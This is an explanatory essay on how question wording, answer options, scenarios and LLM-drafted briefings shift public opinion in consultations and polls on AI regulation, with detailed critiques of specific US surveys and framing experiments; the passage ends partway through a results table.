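# How AI-generated scenarios, questions and briefing material shape public judgments about AI policy

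## What framing material is and where it enters a public consultation

In a public consultation, a government, or an organisation acting for one, asks people for their views on a policy before it is decided. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, sets out ten steps for organisers in its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes*. The first is to find a real problem that the public can help to solve, define it and frame it as a question. This step is hard for artificial intelligence (AI) because few people have a settled view on questions such as whether developers of powerful AI systems should need a licence. Organisers must therefore explain the issue before they ask about it, and the answers depend partly on the explanation. A framing effect is a change in stated judgment that comes from the way someone presents an issue.

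Framing material is everything participants see before or while they give a judgment: the wording of the question, the answers on offer, any scenarios (short accounts of a possible future or situation), the briefing, and messages from the facilitator (the person or program that runs a discussion). Officials, pollsters and academics used to write all of it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now write much of it in response to written instructions called prompts. How much this generated material changes the preferences a consultation reports, and how much power it gives the tool's designer, depend first on the kind of consultation.

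### Polls, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

In a poll, researchers ask a sample of a population the same questions and report what share gave each answer. Respondents spend a few minutes answering and usually see only the questions, so the framing material may total fifty words.

A deliberative poll adds information and discussion to an ordinary opinion poll. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and organisers have used it more than 150 times. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers poll a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. Participants receive briefing materials that the organisers have tried to balance, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and put the groups' questions to experts and politicians with competing views. At the end they answer the original questions again. Their answers can change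 substantially. In South Korea in 2011, the share of participants who thought the country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%, and the share who wanted to continue humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

A citizens' assembly is a group, usually drawn by lot to resemble the wider population, that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. According to the OECD, members hear from experts and interested parties, weigh the evidence with facilitators' help, and draft proposals in their own words. The public authority then replies to each proposal with its reasons. Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* recommends at least four full days in person. Assembly members therefore see far more framing material than poll respondents do, and have more chances to question it.

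### One consultation from start to finish

Suppose a ministry wants to know what the public thinks about rules for advanced AI, and hires a contractor to find out. The contractor plans an online questionnaire for 10,000 people and group discussions for 150 of them, and has an LLM draft most of the text. Somebody makes a choice at seven points: the topic, the question, the answer options, the scenarios, the briefing, the facilitation and the summary.

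The ministry could consult on AI safety, on jobs, or on keeping up with foreign competitors. People invited to discuss jobs will mostly think about jobs. Suppose the ministry settles on a rule requiring companies to get official approval before they release their most capable models.

The contractor now needs a question. It could ask "Should companies have to show that a new AI model is safe before they release it?" or "Should companies need the government's permission to release a new AI model?" Both describe the rule. Chwalisz's first principle is that organisers should phrase the question neutrally and in plain language, and a careful official could defend either version as neutral and plain.

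The answer options matter as much. A forced choice between two statements almost always produces a majority. If the contractor adds "not sure", or a compromise such as independent testing without veto power, that majority may disappear even though nobody has changed their mind. The contractor also chooses the order of the questions, which can change the answers. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) describes an old American survey on whether Communist newspaper reporters should be free to work in the United States. When asked that question on its own, 36% said yes, but 73% did when interviewers had first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Similarly, asking first whether drug companies should have to test medicines before selling them could increase support for requiring tests of AI models.

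The contractor then uses a model to write the scenarios. The prompt might be "write a realistic one-page story about AI in 2035", which leaves the plot to the model. One draft might describe an unapproved system that helps criminals shut down a hospital network, and another might describe an approval process that delays a tool for detecting cancer. Both stories are plausible, but they give readers different reasons to care about the rule.

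To write the briefing, the model condenses several hundred pages of expert evidence into two. It has to choose which experts and numbers to include, and how many lines each expert gets. Even rewriting a text in plain language involves such choices. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, gives an example from iDem, an EU-funded project that develops language tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The original sentence put life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018-20 at 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the simplified version, babies born in those years "were expected to live 77 years if they were boys" and 81 if they were girls. The new sentence is much easier to read, but it rounds the male figure. It also turns life expectancy, which demographers normally calculate from the death rates of those years, into a forecast about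 particular babies.

In the discussions, a facilitator decides who speaks next and which remarks to follow up. "What worries you about this?" and "What would you hope to gain from this?" are both ordinary opening questions, but groups asked one or the other will produce different lists. Someone then condenses the discussion into half a page for the minister. "Participants supported approval, though some worried about cost" and "Participants supported approval provided that costs stay low" could both summarise the same transcript. When participants vote on a draft summary, the draft also becomes framing material. Sharoff describes a Google DeepMind study of this arrangement with 5,734 UK residents, in which participants preferred an LLM's statements of their group's common ground to statements by human mediators. Chwalisz's safeguard for assemblies is to give participants the final say over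 the wording of their recommendations.

### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

Researchers distinguish equivalence frames from emphasis frames. Equivalence frames state the same facts in different words, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment, while emphasis frames stress some considerations over others. Druckman's example of an emphasis frame is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. The contractor's two questions about AI models are emphasis frames because they describe the same rule, but the first draws attention to safety and the second to state control.

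The classic experiment on equivalence frames is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. Their short questionnaires asked university students in California and British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read the outcomes as lives saved, the other as deaths.

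| Wording | Safe programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | Saves 200 people for certain: 72% chose it | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, two-in-three chance of saving nobody: 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die for certain: 22% chose it | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, two-in-three chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the rows describe the same two programmes. On average, each programme leaves 200 survivors. Yet support for the safe programme drops by 50 percentage points when the wording changes from lives saved to deaths.

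Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. On this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. A square root has that property and makes a convenient illustration. In the "saved" wording the reference point is that everyone dies. Saving 200 for certain is worth √200, about 14, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8, so the safe programme wins. In the "deaths" wording the reference point is that everyone lives. Losing 400 for certain then costs √400, which is 20, while a two-in-three chance of losing 600 costs two thirds of √600, about 16, and the gamble looks less bad. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which strengthens the pattern.)

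Druckman notes that the disease problem produces one of the largest equivalence effects on record, so a consultation designer should not expect every change of wording to have as large an effect. He also reran the problem with party labels. Without them, 68% of his student respondents chose the safe programme in the "saved" wording and 24% in the "deaths" wording, a gap of 44 points. The gap shrank to 15 points when the safe programme carried the name of the respondent's own party, and to 11 when it carried the other party's name. People who had a political cue relied on it and paid less attention to the wording. Such cues may be weaker on AI policy, which would let wording have a larger effect, though Druckman did not test this.

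Evidence on real policy problems is even more mixed. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, surveyed 3,510 Americans in January 2020 about school drop-outs, drinking water, plastic in fish and distance from hospitals. Some read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital for emergency care, others that 20% live too far away. Averaged over the four issues, the negative wording raised anger from 3.06 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale and the priority people wanted government to give the problem from 4.29 to 4.57. In a parallel experiment on remedies, support for a policy was almost the same whether respondents read that it would increase the good outcome or reduce the bad one. This sort of wording is therefore more likely to affect a consultation that asks people to rank problems than one that asks them to approve a particular remedy.

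In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 political experiments on framing in general, including emphasis frames. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in studies where people saw competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour.

### Why it matters when a preference moves

Consultations exist so that officials can respond to what people want. Suppose 72% of one group favour the safe programme, but 22% of a similar group do when the same choice is described differently. A minister who hears only one figure will act on it confidently, while hearing both would leave no clear preference to act on. Druckman calls the general requirement preference invariance, meaning that a preference should not depend on arbitrary features of how a choice is described. Participants seem to want this too. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people would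 like their preferences to be independent of the frame, but normally do not know that other frames exist or how those frames would affect their choice. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in their review, arguing that anyone can reframe an issue for themselves, though participants have to think to do it.

Organisers hope for other changes of opinion. If someone drops their support for an approval scheme because they learn at an assembly that regulators have no means of testing AI models, they have responded to a fact. A person who comes to think that public safety matters more than free speech when it comes to a rally has weighed a consideration, and Druckman does not count that as a breach of invariance. He cites experiments by the political scientists Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and colleagues in which emphasis frames worked by leading people to think consciously about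 which considerations mattered more.

Even equivalence frames may convey different information. Sahn and colleagues describe a theory of "information leakage", in which speakers tend to choose negative wording when things are going badly, so listeners reasonably treat the wording as a clue. Somebody who reads that 20% of AI models fail a safety test may infer that 20% is unusually high. That inference is sensible if a knowledgeable person chose the words, but it has no basis if an LLM chose them because of some accident in the prompt.

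Stanford University treats the changes of opinion in a deliberative poll as the conclusions people would reach if they had a chance to become better informed. This is true only if a different but equally fair briefing would lead people to roughly the same conclusions. Comparing answers before and after a single briefing cannot test this, because it does not separate the effects of what people learned from those of what the briefing emphasized.

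### Steering and manipulation

Steering is the difference between the results that two defensible versions of the framing material would produce. The ministry could measure it by randomly assigning each participant one of its two questions. If 61% support approval after the "show that it is safe" wording and 52% after the "permission" wording, the choice of question steers the result by nine points. With 1,000 people per version, chance alone produces gaps of up to about four points in 95% of surveys, so a nine-point gap is very unlikely to be noise, but a three-point gap could easily be. Both versions must be ones a fair-minded organiser might use, because a comparison with a briefing full of false claims would measure the effect of lying.

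The nine-point difference exists even if the ministry chose its wording without much thought. Manipulation is a narrower term, meaning deliberate steering by means that participants cannot see or would not accept. Druckman lists several scholarly definitions, including influence that rests on biased information and influence that leads people to act against their interests. He notes that all of them require knowing what people would have preferred under other, ill-defined conditions. Intent and concealment are easier to look for. A contractor who has the LLM write forty accurate scenarios, tests them privately, keeps the one that raises support most and tells nobody has manipulated the consultation, even though every sentence in the scenario is accurate.

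### What a language model changes

Most of these choices are as old as polling, but LLMs greatly reduce the work involved. Forty scenarios would once have taken a team of writers several weeks. An LLM produces them in minutes, in fluent prose and in whatever style the designer asks for. Sharoff sees benefits in this. Researchers on the iDem project assessed documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations and found that 92% to 96% of the sentences needed simplifying, a job that few public bodies have the staff to do by hand. Sharoff also warns of bias, invented facts, and so much text that it overwhelms the debate. Giving the model a fixed set of reference documents reduces the number of invented facts but doesn't eliminate them.

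A human moderator who habitually asks about worries affects one table of ten people, but an automated facilitator prompted to do the same affects every group in the country, so the errors no longer cancel out across tables. Under Chwalisz's transparency principle, organisers should publish all their materials. This works well for one briefing document that critics can read in an evening. If a tool writes a fresh version for each of 10,000 participants, critics would also need the prompt, the model's name and version, and a sample of its output.

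Amsalem and Zoizner found that competing frames weaken each other, as when voters in an election campaign hear from rival parties. Participants who read everything through one generated tool see an opposing frame only if the designer includes one. Because generated briefings are cheap to produce, a ministry could write two rival versions, give each to a random half of the participants, and publish the difference between the two groups' answers.

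## Question wording in polls on AI oversight

A ministry that gives different versions of a text to random halves of its participants is running what pollsters call a split-ballot experiment. Pollsters usually apply the method to a single question. For a survey on AI, for instance, Pew Research Center (2025) randomly assigned panel members to Form 1 or Form 2 of its questionnaire. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics and other traits, so a gap in their answers that is too wide for chance can be attributed to the form. Without random assignment, a gap between two wordings may also come from different samples, different dates or the questions that people answered just before.

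Many polls on AI policy also use forced choices between two options, often with "not sure" as the only other answer. A forced choice shows which option people prefer, but not how much they like either. The result depends as much on the comparison the pollster picks as on the option being studied.

### The AI Policy Institute's survey

The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and on each question at least five respondents chose oversight for every two who chose the alternative.

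The eight questions differ in the policies they describe as well as in their wording. In one, 59% supported letting government experts test advanced models for national security risks. In another, 71% supported a bill that would require companies to run safety tests before release. In a third, 78% preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation at all. A voter could back the bill and still distrust government testers. The 19-point spread therefore reflects both the wording and the policies, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

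The institute writes that it paired most options with their strongest objection. In the three support-or-oppose questions, which produced 59%, 65% and 71%, respondents did read a supporters' argument and a critics' argument before answering. The question that produced the 78% had no such pairing. Its safeguards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while its no-regulation option said only that users would bear responsibility for illegal activity. A defender of light regulation would have brought up faster drug discovery or competition with China, which the institute lists in its own overview but left out of this question.

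Three other items included no counterargument and drew the highest agreement in the survey, from 82% to 86%. In one, 84% agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. A respondent who accepts the risk but wants companies to deal with it could not answer accurately.

The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research, but AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled polls on AI, calls it "a pro-caution advocacy organization". The institute's *New Polling* presents the results as evidence that voters want lawmakers to act. The institute wrote the questionnaire itself, but it published every question in full, which allows anyone to make the criticisms above. In 2023 it also paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results matched closely. Because YouGov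 used identical wording, this checked the institute's panel but not its questions.

### One ban, two alternatives

The survey's clearest result concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The institute compared three options in pairs: a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, a local data centre whose AI systems must follow safety rules, and a ban on new data centres in the community. It did the same for AI development in general, where the ban would have temporarily made it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's.

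| Pair of options | Data centres | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules against no rules | 73% to 6% | 78% to 8% |
| Ban against no rules | 57% to 21% | 63% to 17% |
| Ban against safety rules | 38% to 47% | 21% to 66% |

Support for the data-centre ban fell from 57% to 38%, although respondents read the same description of the ban both times. A voter might prefer a data centre with rules to no data centre, and no data centre to one without rules. This voter would choose the ban when the alternative is a data centre without rules, but would choose the data centre when it comes with rules. If about a fifth of the sample ranks the options this way, that would explain the whole 19-point drop without anyone changing their preferences.

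The alternatives are different policies rather than different descriptions of one policy, so the drop is not strictly a framing effect. It has the same consequence for a consultation designer, though, because the choice of alternative decides whether the ban wins. Support for the ban on more powerful AI drops even more, by 42 points. From this survey, a campaigner for a ban could truthfully report 63% support and an opponent 21%. If a designer asks a language model to draft the answer options without specifying the alternative, the model chooses it.

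The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* mixes up the results of differently worded questions. It announces "majority support" for a data centre with safeguards, but the figure is 47%. It adds that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept such a data centre, but those figures come from a question that only offered a data centre with safety rules or one without. When respondents could refuse the data centre, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%. The regulated option also came with a list of benefits, including transparency rules and worker retraining, and no stated drawbacks. The list did not address noise or electricity bills, so a resident worried about those could only pick the ban.

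In a university survey taken at about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 61% of 1,320 American adults somewhat or strongly opposed a data centre near their home. This supports the institute's higher figure of 57%, and suggests that people who hear nothing about safeguards tend to assume there will be none.

Forced-choice questions can also produce a ranking that people would not volunteer. When the institute made voters choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% the companies. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in May, voters judged the two separately. There, 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility and 54% said the technology industry should, which suggests that many voters want both.

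### Whether the institute randomized its versions

The AI Policy Institute says in its method section that it tested several topics in multiple framings "using split-sample experiments", so different random groups should have answered the rival versions of a question. The full results in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) include a group size for the two questions that only some respondents answered, on presidential vote (823 people) and party leaning (305). They include none for any of the rival versions. This suggests that all 1,007 people answered every version, though the institute may have left the sizes out.

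If all respondents answered every question in the printed order, those choosing between a ban and a regulated data centre had already seen the unregulated option twice. They had also answered about twenty questions about AI, many of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Either kind of exposure could have affected their answers, but it is hard to guess in which direction.

If the institute did split the sample into thirds, each group had about 336 people. Chance could then produce gaps of up to about seven points, or about ten after allowing for the institute's weighting, which widens its stated margin of error from 3.1 to 4.2 points. The 19-point drop is too large to be chance in either case, though its exact size is less certain. Much smaller differences among the eight oversight questions, such as 65% against 68%, could easily be chance.

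### Experiments in which wording changed little

In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. YouGov soon asked 20,810 American adults about the proposal, in a question that mentioned the signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The poll found that 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it. Critics complained that the question gave only one side.

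YouGov responded with a split-ballot experiment. Between 7 and 11 April it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings. The first group read a bare question about a six-month pause, and 57% supported it (some later accounts give 58%). The second group read the original question about the letter, and support was 61%. The third group also read that critics thought the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits", and support was 60%. Opposition was between 19% and 22% in all three groups.

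With about 333 people per group, the experiment could have failed to detect an effect of less than seven points, so it rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Support for the original wording was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a bigger gap than any among the three wordings. The first poll came just after the letter and followed a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, while the second followed questions about human extinction and sampled only citizens. Timing, context or sample affected support more than the sentence that critics had attacked.

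Later that April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults a similar question. Its version included a neutral answer option and an opposing argument, and referred to "some" technology leaders instead of "more than 1,000". Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed. The organisation attributes the difference to its more neutral wording, but it also used a different panel.

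In an earlier experiment, part of a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly gave each respondent one of three statements, saying that "AI", "robots", or "AI and robots" require careful management. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 82% agreed and 6% disagreed across the three versions, with no statistically significant differences between them. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* shows that this still held after the researchers allowed for people who answered "don't know". The survey also asked about job losses over 10, 20 or 50 years, or with no stated period, and the period made no detectable difference to the answers.

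Zhang and Dafoe's main result is less reassuring than it looks, because agreeing that a technology needs "careful management" does not commit a respondent to any particular policy. A company that wants no new laws can agree that its products need careful management. When four in five people agree with a statement whatever its subject, there is little room for a different subject to produce a measurable effect.

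### Separating a rule's purpose from its author

The AI Policy Institute's options combine several features. Government-led standards, for example, paired a government author with outside checks on companies, so nobody can tell which of the two attracted support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to measure the effects of such features separately. In this method, researchers build proposals from a few features, vary each feature at random, and calculate how much each one changes the chance that people choose a proposal.

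A December 2025 survey asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US to choose between two proposals nine times, three times each for AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal had a purpose (protecting people's safety from AI harms, or strengthening innovation), an author (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international), making eight possible proposals. Before each topic, respondents read a short text that gave benefits and risks at similar length.

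For each feature, the researchers calculated how often people chose the proposals that had it, a figure they call the marginal mean. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also chose government-written proposals more often than company-written ones, and international rules more often than national ones, by roughly 3 points in each case.

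The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and people had to choose on other grounds. If people picked safety with probability *p* when the purposes differed, then 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56, and *p* is about 0.61. So people preferred safety to innovation by roughly 61% to 39% when the two were compared directly. The AI Policy Institute found a margin more than twice as wide, 69% to 19%, when it asked Americans to choose between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI opportunity, but its description of safety review mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

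The institute found 62% to 24% support for government-led over company-led standards, but its company-led option also had firms "evaluating whether they are meeting" their own standards. Objection to that self-evaluation may explain much of the gap, since the conjoint study found that Americans preferred government rules but gave little weight to who wrote them.

Preferences varied by country. The Chinese preference for safety was too small to be statistically reliable. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and respondents in China preferred national to international rules. Americans had no clear preference between the two, though 55% of the institute's respondents supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, in a question that included arguments for and against.

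Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, regardless of its content. That 11.6-point advantage is almost as large as the effect of a rule's purpose. It did not bias their estimates, since each feature appeared equally often in each position, but in a poll with a fixed order it would favour whichever option came first. Pew Research Center (2023) guarded against this by randomly swapping the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" in its question about AI in daily life. The AI Policy Institute says that it ordered its options neutrally, but its published questionnaire does not record any rotation.

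### Polls on blocking state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, but its supporters tried again that autumn. Both sides cited polls that appear to contradict one another.

The technology industry's main evidence came from a June 2025 poll that Morning Consult conducted for TechNet, a trade group. According to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71% of 2,065 voters preferred "a single national development policy" to "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The question had no "don't know" option; on questions about AI laws that did, between 14% and 22% of respondents chose it. Respondents then read statements about the burden of state laws on small companies and the danger of losing to China. Only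 one sentence in the questionnaire argued for the states. At the end, Morning Consult repeated the preference question, introduced with "After learning more", and 76% chose the national policy.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) repeated the exercise in November with 1,978 voters, and the share rose from 71% to 75% after the arguments. The press release, TechNet's *New Poll*, used the 75% figure in its headline. The arguments added only four or five points, even though they were almost entirely one-sided. Most of the majority existed before the arguments and came from the two options respondents were given.

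The November poll also included a split ballot, in which two groups of voters read different wordings. Among 958 voters, 64% agreed that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country. Among another 1,020, who read "large states like California or Texas", 60% agreed. That four-point gap could be due to chance, but disagreement rose from 17% to 23% when the states were named, and that difference is probably real.

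The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank whose scholars had criticised the ten-year block on state AI laws, polled voters about it with YouGov. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55% of 763 voters opposed the block, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. In November, when supporters hoped to attach a similar measure to a military spending bill, the institute's *Poll* found 57% opposed and 19% in favour. Neither question mentioned a national policy that might replace the state laws.

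| Pollster's sponsor | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025, before the arguments | One national policy, or 50 states each making their own | 71% to 29% |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Support or oppose blocking state regulation for ten years | 18% to 55%, with 27% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | States regulate until Congress legislates; states regulate with no such limit; states may not regulate | 50%, 20% and 16%, with 14% unsure |

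A voter could be in the majority in all three polls by preferring national rules, accepting state rules as a stopgap, and liking no rules least. That voter would choose the national policy in TechNet's poll, oppose the block in the Institute for Family Studies' poll, and choose to let states act until Congress does in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Half of the voters chose that last option. TechNet's 71% therefore does not show that voters want Congress to strike down state laws without replacing them, and the 55% does not show that they prefer state laws to a strong federal one. The phrase "development policy" also leaves unclear whether the national rules would be strict or lenient.

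Other groups built their reasons into the question. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70% of voters said Congress should not stop states from enforcing AI laws "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had just led 77 organisations in lobbying against the ban. Voters who agreed with that sentence may have been expressing an opinion about federal power or about protecting children.

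A company-funded poll can also find support for regulation. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75% of Massachusetts voters supported a state AI bill in a poll paid for by Anthropic, an AI developer that has long favoured more government oversight than many of its competitors. In all of these polls the result agreed with the sponsor's position, which is a good reason to check the question's wording before interpreting the percentage.

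### The dispute over Blue Rose Research's poll

In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, attacked *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the slides a Democratic Party messaging document. The slides include the poll questions, so readers can check each charge.

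ITIF mainly objects to a question that made respondents choose between two policies. One would help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting" technology companies' profits. The other would give those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that many economists would dispute the conflict the question presents, since new technology has generally raised living standards over time. However, ITIF's quotation omits the claim, in the middle of the pro-company option, that the incentives would help America outcompete the rest of the world in AI. The question still favors workers, but respondents saw a reason to choose the other option.

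ITIF also says that the pollsters primed people with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite" before asking about AI. The slides do not support this. The "rigged" question came from a December 2025 survey, and Blue Rose put the question about workers and profits to a different sample on 11 March 2026. The phrase about elites using "new technology to further stack the deck" comes from the summary slide. It may have influenced people who read the slides, but it is not among the survey questions that Blue Rose printed.

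ITIF also charges that Blue Rose played down its most balanced result, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic. ITIF treats these figures as the public's real views, and dismisses as science fiction a question in which 69% said that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. But it does not mention a third result on the same slide. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic, 39% pessimistic and 29% unsure. Two similar questions thus gave a near tie and a pessimistic lead of more than two to one. Treating either result as the public's real mood requires a reason for preferring its wording.

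ITIF's strongest criticism concerns the last slide, where Blue Rose ranks more than a thousand videos by how much they increased support for Democrats. The slide also includes a sample script claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, but the slides give no source for the projection. Testing persuasive messages is normal for a political firm, but it differs from finding out what people think, and Blue Rose presents both under one title. ITIF also has a stake, since it ends by recommending its own agenda for helping displaced workers.

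### Whether respondents mean the same thing by "AI"

All these comparisons assume that people answering different questions have the same technology in mind. Zhang and Dafoe tested this by randomly assigning people one of the terms "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asking which of ten products used it. Of those who got "AI", 63% picked virtual assistants and 56% picked driverless cars, but a majority thought that Google Search, Google Translate and Netflix recommendations did not use AI. The choice of term changed the answers for nine of the ten products. People imagined quite different things for "AI" and "robotics", yet gave almost the same answers about the need for careful management, perhaps because almost any machine seems to need it.

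Pollsters define AI for respondents in different ways. Pew's 2023 survey began by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) concluded that the public did not understand well what AI is, and used a pilot survey of 250 people to settle on a definition before its experiments began. Such a definition makes answers comparable, but it also frames the questions that follow. Someone who has just read about speech recognition is likely to think of a less dangerous technology than someone who has just read about bioweapons.

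A Monmouth University poll in early 2023 found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. Two months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% expecting more harm. Rethink Priorities suspects that the results differed partly because Monmouth had described AI as computers "that can think for themselves". The two organisations' different answer scales and samples may also have contributed.

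The newsletter Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* used AI-assisted interviews with 500 American adults to investigate a similar conflict between polls. In 2025 the pollster Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI and found Americans almost evenly split on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited about AI. Second Raven concludes that respondents to the two polls were judging different things as "AI". A question about products makes people think of things they have already chosen to use.

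### What wording moves and what it rarely reverses

Across these polls, wording and answer options most reliably change the size of a majority. Support for a pause varied from 51% to 69%. Support for a federal agency that regulates AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities', although the two questions were very similar. Longer material can also affect answers. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation. Some pollsters reduce the risk by having experts from each side review the arguments before anyone answers.

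The ranking of particular options also changes easily. A temporary ban on more powerful AI wins or loses by more than 40 points depending on the alternative offered, and a data-centre ban goes from winning to losing. General feelings about AI are similarly unstable, with Monmouth and Rethink Priorities getting opposite results.

Support for some government oversight has been much steadier. In each of the American questions above that asked people to choose between a specific form of oversight and either no oversight or leaving it to companies, more people chose the oversight. This was true whether respondents read no arguments, one side's or both sides'. The narrowest lead was 55% to 41%, in the Monmouth poll.

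However, organisations that favour caution wrote many of the oversight questions, and TechNet asked who should make the rules, not whether there should be any. The critics' arguments shown to respondents were mostly general ones about red tape and slower innovation. None of these pollsters asked whether people would still want a safety review if it delayed a particular cancer treatment by a year. Such a question would test majority support more severely than any change of wording so far.

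## Reading about AI's benefits or risks before answering

Participants in a consultation usually read more than a question before they answer. Four research teams have measured how reading a short text about AI changes people's answers. Each team randomly assigned people to read one of several texts or to a control group, which read nothing or only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then answered the same questions. The effects below are differences from the control group.

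In 2025 Brodeur and colleagues recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Most of them read a paragraph of about 140 words on AI and the environment. Readers of the positive paragraph learned that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other policies. Readers of the negative paragraph learned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The researchers also varied whether the information came from a scientist or a news article, which made almost no difference to the answers.

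An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used longer texts. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article about either AI's benefits (426 words) or its risks (405 words). Both articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the benefits article described lessons tailored to each pupil, while the risks article said students might stop learning to write.

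For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The texts were three-paragraph statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A third, balanced statement described the future as uncertain and included both promises. Because the statements combined forecasts with political promises, the effects could come from either.

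The fourth team, at the FrameWorks Institute, mostly tested explanations of what AI is, and its results come after those of the other three.

### Beliefs about AI change more than views on regulation

The three teams used different answer scales, so the last column of the table gives each change in policy views in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. For the environment paragraphs and the news articles, the standard deviation is estimated from the published p-values and group sizes.

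| Text | Change in beliefs about AI | Change in support for regulation or intervention | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative paragraph on the environment | −29.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 | +5.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 | 0.11 |
| Positive paragraph on the environment | +20.5 on the same scale | −4.2 on the same scale (possibly chance) | 0.09 |
| News article on risks | −0.80 on a scale from 1 to 7 | +0.21 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.12 |
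| News article on benefits | +0.40 on the same scale | No reliable change | – |
| Pessimistic politician | 12.1 points more people mention job losses | +6.7 percentage points | 0.14 |
| Balanced politician | 5.5 points more people mention job losses | +4.0 percentage points | 0.08 |
| Optimistic politician | 2.9 points fewer people mention job losses | −2.6 percentage points | 0.05 |

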